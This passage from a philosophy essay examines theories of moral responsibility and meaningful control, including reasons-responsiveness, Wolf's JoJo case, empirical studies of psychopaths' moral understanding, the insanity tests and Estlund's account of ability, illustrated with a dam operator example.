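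In 2006, Fischer became willing to strengthen the reactivity condition so that people with maladies as severe as Fred's would not count as responsible. He imagined "spheres of responsiveness" around an agent. A reaction that occurs only in the outer spheres would not show enough responsiveness for responsibility. He admitted that the borders might be hard to locate, but thought the main parts of the theory would survive the change.

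Someone might defend the original condition by denying that the same process is at work when the house is on fire. Perhaps terror replaces Fred's usual way of deciding, so his response to the fire is no evidence about the process that kept him at home. Assessing this defence requires knowing when two processes count as the same. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no well worked-out theory of this and rely on what seems natural. This is a serious gap, because someone could make the same claim about nearly any powerful incentive, and the verdict on Fred would then depend on how we chose to describe his mental processes.

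### Making the process one's own

A process does not give a person guidance control unless it is their own, even if it is very responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza imagine Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon implants new preferences in her without her knowledge, and she becomes firmly opposed to it. The new preferences respond to reasons, in that she would support abortion if she recognised good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza still think that she is not responsible, at least at first, for what she does because of them.

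According to their theory, a person makes a process their own by taking responsibility for it, which usually happens gradually in the course of a moral education. Fischer gives three requirements:

- the person sees that their choices and actions have effects in the world;
- they accept that they are a fair target of reactions such as resentment because of how they use this power;
- these beliefs rest on the evidence in an appropriate way.

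Taking responsibility for a process does not require controlling every part of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The person knows that the coin will land at random and has chosen to rely on it, so they can't blame the coin for the outcome.

The requirement about evidence helps explain cases of brainwashing. Suppose a sect brainwashes a man into planting a bomb. He chooses the time carefully and would change the plan if the police arrived, so he has causal control and reasons flexibly. He may sincerely believe that the decision is his own. But if the sect produced that belief as part of the brainwashing, it is not based on the evidence in the right way, and he has not taken responsibility for the process behind his decision.

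Mele attacked the requirement that people accept being fair targets of others' moral reactions. He described Phil, who has concluded after long reflection that nobody is ever morally responsible, but who still cares about other people's wellbeing and acts accordingly. It would be strange if Phil escaped responsibility by adopting a philosophical theory. Fischer and Ravizza initially held that he did, comparing him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and becomes passive about where the boat goes. Fischer later said that he would consider dropping this requirement and keeping the other two. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition includes a similar but weaker requirement, that people understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions. They also have a practical reason to keep it, since a commander who thinks that nobody can hold her to account may be less careful.

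Ownership sometimes decides a case that responsiveness leaves open. Judith, another of Fischer and Ravizza's characters, has always been peaceful, but scientists secretly implant in her an extremely strong urge to hit a friend. She could resist it if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks she is to blame for giving in, because the urge is not irresistible. Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe. Judith, like Fred, would respond only to an extreme reason, but they assume that Fred's phobia developed in a way that leaves the process his own, while Judith's urge came from the scientists. They call this distinction "a subtle discrimination", and it is not obvious that an ordinary phobia belongs to a person in any way that matters for responsibility.

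It is also difficult to say which outside influences prevent ownership, since parents shape their children's values without asking them. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, the free will sceptic Derk Pereboom discusses Fischer's view that an agent called Plum is not responsible if someone manipulates him directly and immediately, but can be responsible if someone only designed him at the beginning of his life. Fischer thinks the directly manipulated Plum is not responsible because he does not meet the ownership condition.

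### Assessing the agent instead of the mechanism

Some philosophers would avoid the problem of identifying mechanisms by asking whether the person, rather than a mechanism, responds to reasons. Michael McKenna has argued for this approach. He had earlier proposed a smaller repair, which Coates and Swenson find plausible. It requires reactions in more than one possible situation, but in a narrower pattern than receptivity requires. *Mechanisms that respond to reasons* (2012) defends an Aristotelian version of the view that people are what respond to reasons. It puts the number of such "mechanisms" on the planet at about 6.6 billion, one for each person.

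In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) draw on criminal law and ideas about moral responsibility. They hold that responsibility depends on whether the person had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Such an opportunity requires normative competence, the ability to understand moral reasons and act on them, and situational control, the absence of outside pressures, such as threats, that would take the opportunity away. Normative competence has a cognitive side and a volitional side, which correspond roughly to receptivity and reactivity to reasons.

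In Fred's case, this lets us ask directly whether he had a fair opportunity to attend the wedding, without having to decide whether a fire would set off a different mechanism. His ten years indoors are good evidence that he did not, and the fact that he would flee a fire hardly outweighs that evidence.

Fischer and Ravizza looked at mechanisms because of cases like Frankfurt's murderer. She would have committed the murder even if there had been a good reason to stop, because the neuroscientist would have made her. She seems unresponsive as an agent, although her reasoning is as responsive as anyone's. An agent-based theory therefore has to leave the neuroscientist out when it assesses her abilities. It must also assess people as they are when they act, because the man with the drugged drink may respond to reasons very well on every other night.

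### Responsibility in degrees

Coates and Swenson keep Fischer and Ravizza's conditions as a minimum and add that people who meet them can be more or less responsible. In their main example, two friends each promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia has been depressed and could not get herself off the couch. Thomas was watching a favourite film and did not feel like coming. Both would have got up for a million dollars, or if the building had caught fire, so both count as weakly reactive to reasons, but Thomas still seems more to blame.

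Coates and Swenson explain this by how different things would have to be for each of them to act on a sufficient reason. A slightly duller film might have been enough for Thomas, while Marcia would have needed something on the scale of the fire or the money. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and the nearest one in which Thomas reacts is closer to the actual world than the nearest one in which Marcia does. The closer that world is, the more reactive and responsible the person is.

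Measuring responsibility by closeness has an apparent problem. Suppose Fred lives next to a fireworks factory that almost caught fire on the day of the wedding. A world in which his house burns is then very close, but this surely doesn't make him more responsible for staying at home. Coates and Swenson could reply that only the causes leading to the action should be compared, as they say about the neuroscientist in Frankfurt's example. A chain of causes that includes terror of a fire is very different from the one that kept Fred indoors, however likely the fire was. They admit that they have no complete account of similarity between worlds.

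Receptivity also comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson compare Alexandra, who is 14, with Davis, who is 37. Each has robbed a shop but would have refrained if they had noticed the security cameras, so the two may react to reasons equally readily. Alexandra is less responsible because people her age are usually less able to appreciate the importance of moral reasons and apply them less consistently.

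Fischer and Ravizza could agree with much of this, though they would phrase it differently. They treat responsibility as all-or-nothing but allow blameworthiness to vary.

### The frozen operator

The dam operator who freezes at the sight of the family knows that he should lower the gate, so he is receptive to reasons. But at least for the moment, he cannot act on them.

The operator's stillness is also more a failure to act than an action. Fischer extends guidance control to such failures in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*. Some of them depend on earlier behaviour. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Betty, who sleeps through the time when she should have mown the lawn, and suggest treating her stillness as a consequence of something like setting the alarm too late. The operator has probably done nothing comparable, unless he ignored earlier attacks of panic.

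On Fischer and Ravizza's original theory, if nothing could have got him to lower the gate while he was panicking, his panic is like an irresistible urge and he is not responsible for the flood. If he would have lowered it on recognising his own daughter among the campers, he is weakly reactive to reasons. The theory holds that someone who can react to one reason to act can react to any other, so he was also able to respond to the strangers, and he is responsible for failing to, though perhaps not to blame. Under the stricter condition that Fischer was later willing to consider, the imagined reaction to the daughter might be too remote a possibility to make her father responsible.

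Observers may not know how severe the operator's panic was, and the operator himself may not know whether he could have moved. An inquiry into the flood would therefore probably need findings about how people select actions and control themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, such findings can help apply theories of responsibility to difficult cases.

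An agent-based account could go wrong here by judging the operator on what he is like in general, since on a calm evening he lowers the gate whenever he should. The relevant question is whether he had a fair opportunity to lower it that night. On Brink and Nelkin's approach, a panic he could not overcome would deprive him of the volitional side of normative competence. His case differs from that of Jacinta, an invented driver in Porter's (2021) *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. Her self-driving car prompts her to take over when a child runs into the road, but gives her too little time. Even if she is calm and competent, she has no fair opportunity to prevent the collision. The operator has enough time and a working lever, but his panic stops him.

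Coates and Swenson's account allows for degrees of responsibility. If a colleague's shout would have unfrozen the operator, he came close to acting on the reason he recognised, and he is more responsible than someone who would have acted only if circumstances had changed far more drastically. If nothing would have led him to act, he falls below the minimum needed to be responsible at all.

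## The capacity to understand moral reasons

A dam operator who cannot see why lives matter may still plan well. He can read a forecast, keep to a schedule and work out how fast the channel will fill, and he would delay a release if someone paid him to. He lacks guidance control on Fischer and Ravizza's theory because he recognises no moral reasons. But he drowns the campers knowingly and on purpose, and many people would blame him without asking what he was able to understand.

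*Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes a dispute over what abilities people need to be responsible for what they do. Some philosophers think it is enough that people can reason about how to act and govern themselves accordingly. Others think people must also be able to grasp moral reasons and respond to them, an ability called normative competence.

### JoJo, the dictator's son

The best-known example of someone who lacks normative competence is JoJo, from Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, grows up at his father's side and comes to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes.

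Wolf was criticising theories on which people are responsible for an action if it comes from their "deep self", meaning the desires or values they most fully endorse. These theories can explain why a kleptomaniac who hates her urge to steal isn't responsible for stealing. But JoJo's cruelty comes from his deepest ideals. Wolf still thought it "dubious at best" that he was responsible, since it was unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

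Wolf explained this by arguing that JoJo lacks sanity, in a sense she took from criminal law, because he is unable to know right from wrong. The explanation cannot be that he did not choose his deep self, since nobody creates their own deep self from nothing and everyone would then be excused. To be responsible, a person only has to be sane, however she came to be so. Wolf drew the same conclusion, in a weaker form, about the slaveholders of the 1850s, the Nazis of the 1930s and many male chauvinists of her father's generation. She thought them less than fully responsible because their societies had given them mistaken values that they could not help having.

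In her 1990 book *Freedom Within Reason*, Wolf described what JoJo lacks as the ability to do the right thing for the right reason. *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”* (Russell, 2024) explains that this involves both recognising the right thing to do and being able to do it. R. Jay Wallace's *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) requires very similar abilities, which he calls powers of reflective self-control. These are the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to regulate one's behaviour by them. Wallace bases this requirement on fairness. He thinks it is unfair to hold people to moral demands that they cannot grasp, just as it would be unreasonable to expect a new immigrant to speak the language as fluently as a native.

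Being able to apply a moral reason takes more than memorising a rule. Someone who has learned that hitting people is wrong, but does not understand why, may see no objection to scalding them because the rule does not mention it.

Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested whether other people share Wolf's judgement about JoJo. They wrote three versions of the story and gave each to 30 students, who rated how blameworthy JoJo was from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

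| Version of the story | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| A cruel dictator, with nothing said about his upbringing | 5.8 |
| JoJo, raised by his father in a country cut off from the world | 4.77 |
| The same JoJo, who at 21 also spends a year abroad and sees leaders treat people with respect | 4.93 |

JoJo's upbringing significantly lowered ratings of his blameworthiness, but nobody who read Wolf's version thought he was not blameworthy at all. The year abroad made no significant difference. This surprised Faraci and Shoemaker, who had expected people to be lenient towards JoJo because he had never encountered other values.

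The survey is small, but it suggests that Wolf cannot assume people will excuse JoJo. It does not refute her theory, because the students may not have believed that he was unable to know better. Faraci and Shoemaker's own classes had found this very hard to believe. The students may therefore have been judging a man who doesn't know that torture is wrong, instead of one who can't know it. Faraci and Shoemaker think Wolf moves too quickly from not knowing to being unable to know. The difference also matters for control, since an operator who has never thought about the campers may only need someone to talk to him.

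### Praise, blame and the ability to do otherwise

If JoJo escapes blame because he could not have acted well, then people who could not have acted badly might seem to deserve no praise. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought they deserved none. An ancient author had written that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be anything else. Reid replied that this, taken literally, is praise for Cato's natural constitution rather than for Cato himself.

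Wolf disagrees. In *Asymmetrical freedom* (1980), she defended the view, now called the asymmetry thesis, that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise does not. For example, a swimmer who sees a child drowning might find the reason to help so compelling that she could not have chosen to stay on the beach. Wolf sees no reason to think the swimmer would be freer, or would deserve more credit, if she had also been able to let the child drown.

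Wolf derives both halves of the thesis from one condition, the ability to do the right thing for the right reason, although the thesis sounds like a double standard. The swimmer proves that she has this ability by using it. Someone who does wrong has not used it, so we have to ask whether she could have. Wolf's example is Rose, a professor who watches television when she should be grading papers. Rose has the skills and knowledge she needs, and nothing prevents her from using them. She is to blame because she could have done the right thing, which JoJo could not.

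Wallace thinks Wolf asks for too much. In his view, Rose needs only the general powers of reflective self-control, whether or not she could have used them that evening. We can fairly expect a professional ballplayer to make an easy catch, and if he drops the ball, that does not show that he lacks the skill. Wallace also doubts that Wolf can explain when something "prevents" a person from using their powers. She counts psychological compulsion as an obstacle but not the physical causes of an action, even if these made the action inevitable. Wallace points out that an incompatibilist will ask why physical inevitability doesn't count too.

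Frankfurt's murderer is another problem for the thesis. She could not have avoided the murder, because the neuroscientist would have stepped in if she had decided against it, yet she still seems blameworthy. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that addiction and similar conditions excuse people because they damage the ability to respond to reasons, not because they remove alternatives.

The claim about praise is easier to defend. Mayr (2019), in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, supports a restricted version of it by noting that moral norms can forbid us even to treat some courses of action as options. A decent operator who sees tents on his screen does not weigh the campers' lives against his own convenience. If drowning them is unthinkable for him, that does not make his control of the gate defective. Article 36 holds that the law of war draws its authority from people who are free to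 break it, which is closer to Reid's view.

Russell doubts that Wolf can distinguish Rose's case from JoJo's. If we knew enough about Rose, we might find that a poor moral education, stress or lack of sleep explained her evening on the sofa, and she did not choose these any more than JoJo chose his father. Wolf accepts that the ability to do otherwise comes in degrees and that we often can't tell how hard it was for someone to act well. Russell thinks this makes it difficult to excuse some people without excusing everybody. The difficulty is greatest for theories that try to remove all luck from blame. Defenders of a less ambitious theory could reply that Rose would probably have gone back to her papers if a colleague had reminded her of them, whereas no reminder would have changed what JoJo did.

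### What psychopaths understand

Psychopaths, unlike JoJo, are real, and they seem to combine intelligent planning with moral blindness. According to Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, clinicians usually measure psychopathy with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. The condition's traits include superficial charm, constant lying, impulsivity and a profound lack of empathy, guilt and remorse. Psychopathy comes in degrees. Fewer than one person in a hundred is above the usual threshold for diagnosis, but psychopaths make up a disproportionately large share of prisoners.

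Many studies have used a task that psychologists first developed for children. The experimenter describes some bad behaviour and asks whether it would be all right if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. On this test, a rule is conventional if an authority can suspend it, and moral if not.

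In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave this task to patients in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classified as having "psychopathic disorder". *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that they struggled to tell the two kinds of rule apart. Blair argued that people who don't feel for victims never learn that suffering is a reason in itself, so they see hurting someone as breaking a rule like any other.

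The patients' answers do not fit this explanation neatly. Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that someone who thought all rules were mere conventions should say that a teacher could suspend any of them. But the patients in Blair's small sample tended to say that nothing on the list was ever acceptable. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed to gain release.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed the incentive to declare every offence wrong. They gave offenders a list of offences, told them that exactly half would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick out that half. Psychopathic offenders now sorted the list as accurately as the others.

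This result may show less than it seems to. Levy argues that under the new instructions, participants only had to predict what most people think, not give their own view. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will condemn without condemning them herself. Telling participants that half of the items belonged in each group also made the task easier. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in the answers, as one would expect if participants were working out how others use moral words. Although overall psychopathy made no difference, participants with more of its emotional traits did worse.

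Other studies are also mixed. Levy cites research in which adolescent offenders with strong psychopathic traits knew which acts count as moral wrongs but could not reliably say which would still be wrong if an authority allowed them. In studies that divide morality into several areas, psychopaths score lower than other people on harm and fairness but about the same on authority, loyalty and purity. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that asked some participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits are linked both to people's own standards and to their grasp of society's.

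The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* notes that several studies with standard moral dilemmas found no impairment. It argues that these dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply through verbal reasoning alone, and that researchers should ask separately about causing distress.

Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators tried to avoid verbal reasoning altogether. They briefly showed prisoners a word such as "murder" and measured whether it made their next response more negative. It did in prisoners with few psychopathic traits, but the effect was much weaker or absent in those with many, although negative words unrelated to morality affected them as usual. The reactions take less than a second, so they are hard to fake. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral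 rules but do not appreciate them.

That conclusion depends on a contestable link between appreciating that something is wrong and reacting quickly and negatively to a word. A surgeon who no longer flinches at "blood" still knows why bleeding is dangerous. The children's task is also an imperfect measure of moral understanding. People can waive some plainly moral rules, as when a boxer permits his opponent to punch him. Shoemaker (2011), in *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, argues that the distinction cannot settle whether psychopaths are responsible. Taken together, the studies make it likely that many psychopaths can identify what other people call wrong, but it is much less certain that psychopaths see another person's suffering as a reason to stop.

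### The case for excusing psychopaths

The psychologist Cordelia Fine and the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argue that psychopaths lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. Levy agrees that they probably lack it, but he offers another argument for people who are unsure. He claims that the blame a person deserves depends partly on what they intend and which considerations they knowingly set aside. If psychopaths cannot intend the worst kind of wrong, they do not deserve the full blame for it, even if they know the rules.

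To show this, Levy returns to the anthropologist. Suppose the people she lives among have a rule she thinks baseless, and she breaks it for convenience. She knows it is a rule, but she is not defying anything she recognises as a moral reason. Levy thinks a psychopath is in this position with every rule against causing distress. Imagine a psychopath in a slave-owning society who can't be bothered to help hunt down a runaway, which his neighbours regard as a duty. We would not blame him for ignoring that "duty", but from his point of view ignoring the rule against murder is no different.

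The comparison has a limit, which Levy partly acknowledges. The anthropologist knows that breaking the rule may upset her hosts and counts this against doing it, whereas the psychopath knows that his actions may upset people but doesn't care. Someone who wants to blame him will say that this indifference is what is wrong with him.

Levy's other argument concerns what psychopaths understand about people. Killing a person is worse than killing most animals, he says, partly because it destroys the plans and projects that give shape to a life. To understand this, one has to be able to imagine oneself in the past and the future, which psychologists call mental time travel. Levy cites evidence that many psychopaths are bad at it. One prisoner said he was going to work as an architect, a pilot, a surgeon and a chef, though he wasn't qualified for any of these jobs. Another said that harming people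 made him feel no worse than squashing a bug. If psychopaths have only a limited idea of what a person is, Levy argues, they cannot intend the distinctive harm that murder does.

This argument applies to fewer people. Levy grants that some successful psychopaths pursue long-term plans well, and that the relevant abilities probably come in degrees. He also assumes that blame should depend on the content of an action. His arguments therefore support reducing blame by different amounts for different psychopaths, and completely excusing at most some of them.

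### Contempt without moral understanding

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert think that psychopaths can deserve full blame. In *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, Talbert (2021) argues that a psychopath who hurts you for gain may have no concept of your moral standing, but he has considered what to do and judged that your pain is no reason to refrain. You have good grounds to reject that judgement and to resent him for acting on it.

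Talbert imagines two people who each injure you to get something they want, without wondering whether it is justified. One is a psychopath who cannot understand that it is wrong. The other is able to understand this but doesn't use that ability. They are otherwise alike, since they know the same facts and act from the same motives. Talbert does not believe that an unused ability can make resentment appropriate towards one and not the other.

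Dana Nelkin replies that failing to respect someone is not the same as disrespecting them. She uses the philosopher Gary Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature that can think only about what is tasty and how to get it. If Psychlops eats you, it has in a sense "judged" that your death doesn't matter, but it is too simple to be malicious. Nelkin suspects that a psychopath, who also cannot see other people's interests as reasons, shows no more ill will than Psychlops.

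Talbert answers that psychopaths have a much richer mental life than Psychlops. They live among us as colleagues and relatives, weigh many kinds of reason, and can oppose what we want just because we want it. This difference is real, but it may not support his argument. An extremely intelligent Psychlops would be more dangerous than the original, but it is not obvious that intelligence alone would make it act from contempt rather than appetite.

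Nelkin also imagines the opposite case, a psychopath who gives people treats because he enjoys seeing them have fun, in the way he enjoys car chases. She would not call him kind, because he does nothing for their sake. By the same reasoning, someone who merely enjoys other people's pain is not cruel. Talbert grants that the treat-giving psychopath falls short of love, but thinks something like gratitude would still be a natural response to him, since he is drawn to what is in fact good. Resentment would then be a natural response to a psychopath who enjoys other people's pain.

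He adds that Nelkin's argument may prove too much. If cruelty requires a judgement about the victim's moral standing, then an ordinary thoughtless thief, who makes no such judgement, is not cruel either. Blame would then require that people actually understand they are doing wrong, not just that they are able to understand it. Few people would accept this, because it would excuse anyone who avoided thinking about morality.

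Ordinary feelings do not settle whether responsible people must be open to moral criticism. In the introduction to his anthology *Free Will* (1982), Watson described watching a television documentary about an American Nazi. He loathed the man and suspected that no moral argument could reach him, which made him "all the more detestable". Watson noticed a tension between this reaction and the idea that responsibility requires such openness, since the people least able to hear moral criticism can seem to deserve it most.

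### Different kinds of responsibility

Watson later tried to relieve the tension by distinguishing two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to a person if it reflects their character or values. A person is accountable for an action if it is fitting to make moral demands of them and to resent them for falling short. Watson thinks that psychopaths really are cruel, but that it makes no sense to hold them to demands they cannot recognise. Nelkin denies that psychopaths are responsible in either sense. Talbert thinks they are responsible in both, because cruelty that is truly a person's own is enough to make resentment fitting.

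David Shoemaker adds a third kind of responsibility, answerability, which depends on the judgements behind an action. We hold people answerable when we ask them why they did one thing and not another. A psychopath can often answer this question, though his answer may leave out what matters most to the victim.

The distinction explains why people disagree about JoJo without misunderstanding each other. The students who rated him blameworthy may have meant that his cruelty was his own, which Wolf never denied. The distinction leaves open which kind of responsibility meaningful control requires, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition suggests accountability, because it mentions other people's legitimate moral reactions.

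### Knowing, appreciating and conforming

Criminal courts use two main tests of insanity to decide such cases. English judges laid down the M'Naghten rule in 1843, after a jury acquitted Daniel M'Naghten, who had killed the Prime Minister's secretary while suffering from delusions of persecution. Under the rule, a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong.

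In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model statutes, proposed a broader test in section 4.01 of its Model Penal Code. Under this test, a defendant is not responsible if, because of mental disease or defect, he lacked substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct was wrongful or to conform it to the law. The first capacity roughly matches receptivity to reasons, and the second roughly matches reactivity to them.

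| | M'Naghten rule | Model Penal Code, section 4.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | did not know the act was wrong | lacked substantial capacity to appreciate that it was wrongful |
| Self-control | no test | lacked substantial capacity to conform to the law |
| Repeated offending | no express exclusion | an abnormality that shows itself only in repeated offending or antisocial conduct does not count |

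A psychopath who can say that murder is wrong will probably count as sane under the M'Naghten rule. This is less certain under the Model Penal Code, because someone may know that an act is forbidden without appreciating why. Sinnott-Armstrong complains that statutes and cases leave "appreciation" vague, and he proposes to measure it by the quick reactions in his priming task.

The exclusion for repeated offending makes it difficult for psychopaths to use the defence, and it prevents a circular argument in which a long criminal record proves the illness that then excuses the crimes. But it covers only conditions whose sole sign is repeated offending. If the finding holds up, a weak response to the word "murder" in a laboratory would be another sign, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply. Sinnott-Armstrong would like courts to find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity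 and send them to secure institutions for management and treatment. He does not think releasing them would be safe.

JoJo would probably not be excused under either test, because his judgement was distorted by an evil education, not by a mental disease. Wolf borrowed the idea of sanity from the law and broadened it considerably, so her theory would excuse people whom no court would.

### What moral blindness means for control

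On Wolf's and Wallace's accounts, blame depends on meaningful control. The operator who cannot see why lives matter cannot use moral reasons to decide how to operate the gate, so it is unfair to blame him for the flood. JoJo has causal control over a country but lacks meaningful control for the same reason.

Levy's argument suggests that meaningful control may be partial. If psychopaths grasp loyalty and authority better than harm, an operator of this kind might respond properly to a promise to his crew but not at all to the danger to the campers. He would then have meaningful control over some of what he does at the dam, but not over the most important decision, which concerns the campers' safety.

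If Scanlon, Smith and Talbert are right, the operator is to blame for the drownings, and the middle version of premise 1 is false as a claim about responsibility. It still holds as a claim about guidance, and Talbert's argument assumes that the psychopath cannot respond to moral reasons. An employer who cares about the campers therefore has the same reason to keep the operator away from the lever, whichever side is right about blame.

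Rules can make up for part of what he lacks. Suppose his employer orders him never to raise the gate while tents are on the screen, and he obeys because he wants to keep his job. On most evenings he will then act as a caring operator would. But if he sees a child swimming in the channel and no tents, the rule does not require him to wait, and he has no other reason to. A caring operator would understand what the rule was for and leave the gate down.

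## Unable or unwilling: the lack of moral motivation

The indifferent dam operator spared strangers last summer, but tonight he raises the gate so he can get home for a match. He knows without a rule what a caring colleague would do. The strongest version of premise 1 still implies that he lacks meaningful control, because he isn't motivated to do it. This is hard to believe, because a person who could do right and chooses not to seems fully in control.

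Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the people who are supposed to intervene to be motivated as well as capable. But people can lack motivation for different reasons, some of which have nothing to do with control.

### Four ways to be unmoved

Imagine that four people have each promised to visit a friend in hospital this evening, and none of them goes.

- Unused ability: one of them is enjoying a film. He knows he should go and could easily get up, but he stays on the sofa.
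- Motivational incapacity: another has such a horror of hospitals that she can't bring herself to set out, although she badly wants to be able to.
- Settled indifference: another has not cared about this friend, or anyone else, for years. He agrees that people ought to keep their promises, in the way he agrees that they ought to floss.
- Outweighed motivation: another wants to go, but her manager has offered her double pay to work late, or has threatened to sack her if she leaves.

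The friend goes without a visit whichever of the four fails to come. All four have causal control over whether they visit, because they would get there if they decided to go. One kind of case can also gradually turn into another. A man who keeps choosing films over his friends may eventually stop caring about his friends.

### Wrongdoers who know better

Fischer and Ravizza's theory counts the man with the film as responsible, since guidance control does not require a good motive. A strong reason not to require one is that people who lacked moral motivation would then not control their conduct, so they would be excused for doing wrong, and those with the worst motives would have the strongest excuse.

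Estlund (2011) argues, in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, that morality can require people to act well even when they are too selfish to bring themselves to do it. A wrongdoer therefore can't escape the requirement by claiming that his selfishness makes him unable, rather than merely unwilling, to meet it. The paper defends demanding theories of justice against the complaint that human beings are too selfish to live by them. Its main example is an economy imagined by Joseph Carens, in which everyone tries to earn as much as possible and taxes then make all incomes equal. Critics say that people will never bring themselves to work hard on those terms. Estlund grants this for the sake of argument but denies that it refutes the theory.

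His argument depends on distinguishing the claim that a person won't do something from the claims that she can't do it and that she can't will it, meaning she can't bring herself to do it. He accepts that "ought" implies "can", so a real inability would cancel a moral requirement. Unwillingness would not, since people often fail to do things they could easily do. The dispute is over people who can't will an action when nothing else prevents them from doing it.

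Estlund proposes that a person is able to do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. It is possible to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on the first attempt, but nobody has the ability to do so, because trying hard doesn't help. Joe may be so uncaring that he is certain never to try to help his neighbour, but he is still able to help her, because he would tend to succeed if he tried.

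Estlund then describes Bill, who dumps his household rubbish at the roadside because this is easier than wrapping it and putting it out for collection. Bill is so selfish that he can't thoroughly will to stop, though he has no phobia or illness and wishes he had more willpower. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that this frees him from the requirement not to dump. The same answer would apply to each person even if everyone were like Bill and made the same claim.

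Part of this reasoning infers that Bill can stop dumping from the premises that he clearly ought to stop and that people can do whatever they ought to do. A reader who doubts that Bill can stop may instead reject a premise, for instance by denying that "ought" implies "can". *Reply to Wiens* (Estlund 2015) defends the claim that people may be able to do what they cannot bring themselves to do, which David Wiens had challenged. The example of Bill is still persuasive, because his only obstacle is that he prefers his own convenience.

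Someone who can do a task may still be unreliable. Estlund discusses Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's character Professor Procrastinate, who has a duty to accept and write a book review but will never write it if he accepts. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought not to accept. Estlund takes no side, but points out that even if they are right, the professor still has a duty to accept the review and write it. An editor can therefore have good reason to pass him over while knowing that he could write the review.

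### The red sweets

Estlund's definition of ability belongs to an old family of theories. David Hume wrote that liberty is a power of acting or not acting "according to the determinations of the will". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states the modern version, called the conditional analysis: a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.

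In 1968, Keith Lehrer published a famous counterexample to the view that people are able to do whatever they would do if they chose to. He imagines being offered a bowl of sweets that contains small round red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, since his arm works and the bowl is within reach. But he can't choose to, so he is "utterly unable to touch one".

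The example assumes only that something in a person's mind can make an action impossible for them, as a locked door can. It doesn't depend on any view about whether all events have causes.

Defenders of the conditional analysis have tried several repairs. One is that Lehrer's man has a non-psychological ability to take the sweet and lacks only a psychological one. The Encyclopedia replies that our ordinary idea of ability seems to include both. Donald Davidson suggested asking what the agent would do if he had beliefs and desires that gave him a reason to act, rather than what he would do if he tried. But the man's aversion may be what stops him from wanting a red sweet. More recently, Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that a person can do something if she would do it by trying to perform some "practically available" action. This does not explain why choosing a red sweet is available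 to most of us but not to Lehrer's man. Kearl and Wallace believe the problem is general, because conditional theories try to explain what ability is while assuming that people can perform basic actions.

The conditional analysis also has trouble with people who try and fail. A good golfer who misses an easy putt did have the ability to sink it. Many philosophers would say that she had the general ability but not the specific one. In the Encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she has no racket or ball. Similarly, the woman who dreads hospitals knows how to visit people and often does, but tonight her fear leaves her without the specific ability.

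Estlund's definition is conditional, so it implies that Lehrer's man is able to take a red sweet. Estlund sets aside "clinical" cases such as addictions, phobias and compulsions, and allows that some of them may cancel a requirement. Lehrer's example therefore doesn't refute Estlund's claim about Bill. But it creates a problem, because Bill and Lehrer's man can both truthfully say, "I can't bring myself to do it," and calling only one of them clinical doesn't explain the difference.

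### The glass bridge

A later example of Estlund's partly explains this. The Skywalk at the Grand Canyon is a glass-floored walkway 4,000 feet above the river, and some visitors can't bring themselves to step onto it. Suppose someone could save several lives only by crossing such a bridge, and fear stops her. Estlund thinks that her fear lessens the blame she deserves, but that she still acted wrongly, because her fear didn't change the claim that the people on the far side had on her.

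Her fear explains her failure to cross, and so excuses it, only if the danger to those people motivated her to cross and the fear held her back. If she didn't care whether they lived, fear isn't what stopped her, even if it would have stopped her had she cared.

Small changes to the example can reveal which explanation is right. Estlund imagines a person who can't cross the bridge to save a human being but can cross to save a cat, and another who can cross only for people of her own race. Both may be afraid of heights, but that fear alone would keep them off the bridge whoever was in danger, so their behaviour suggests that they also have the wrong concerns.

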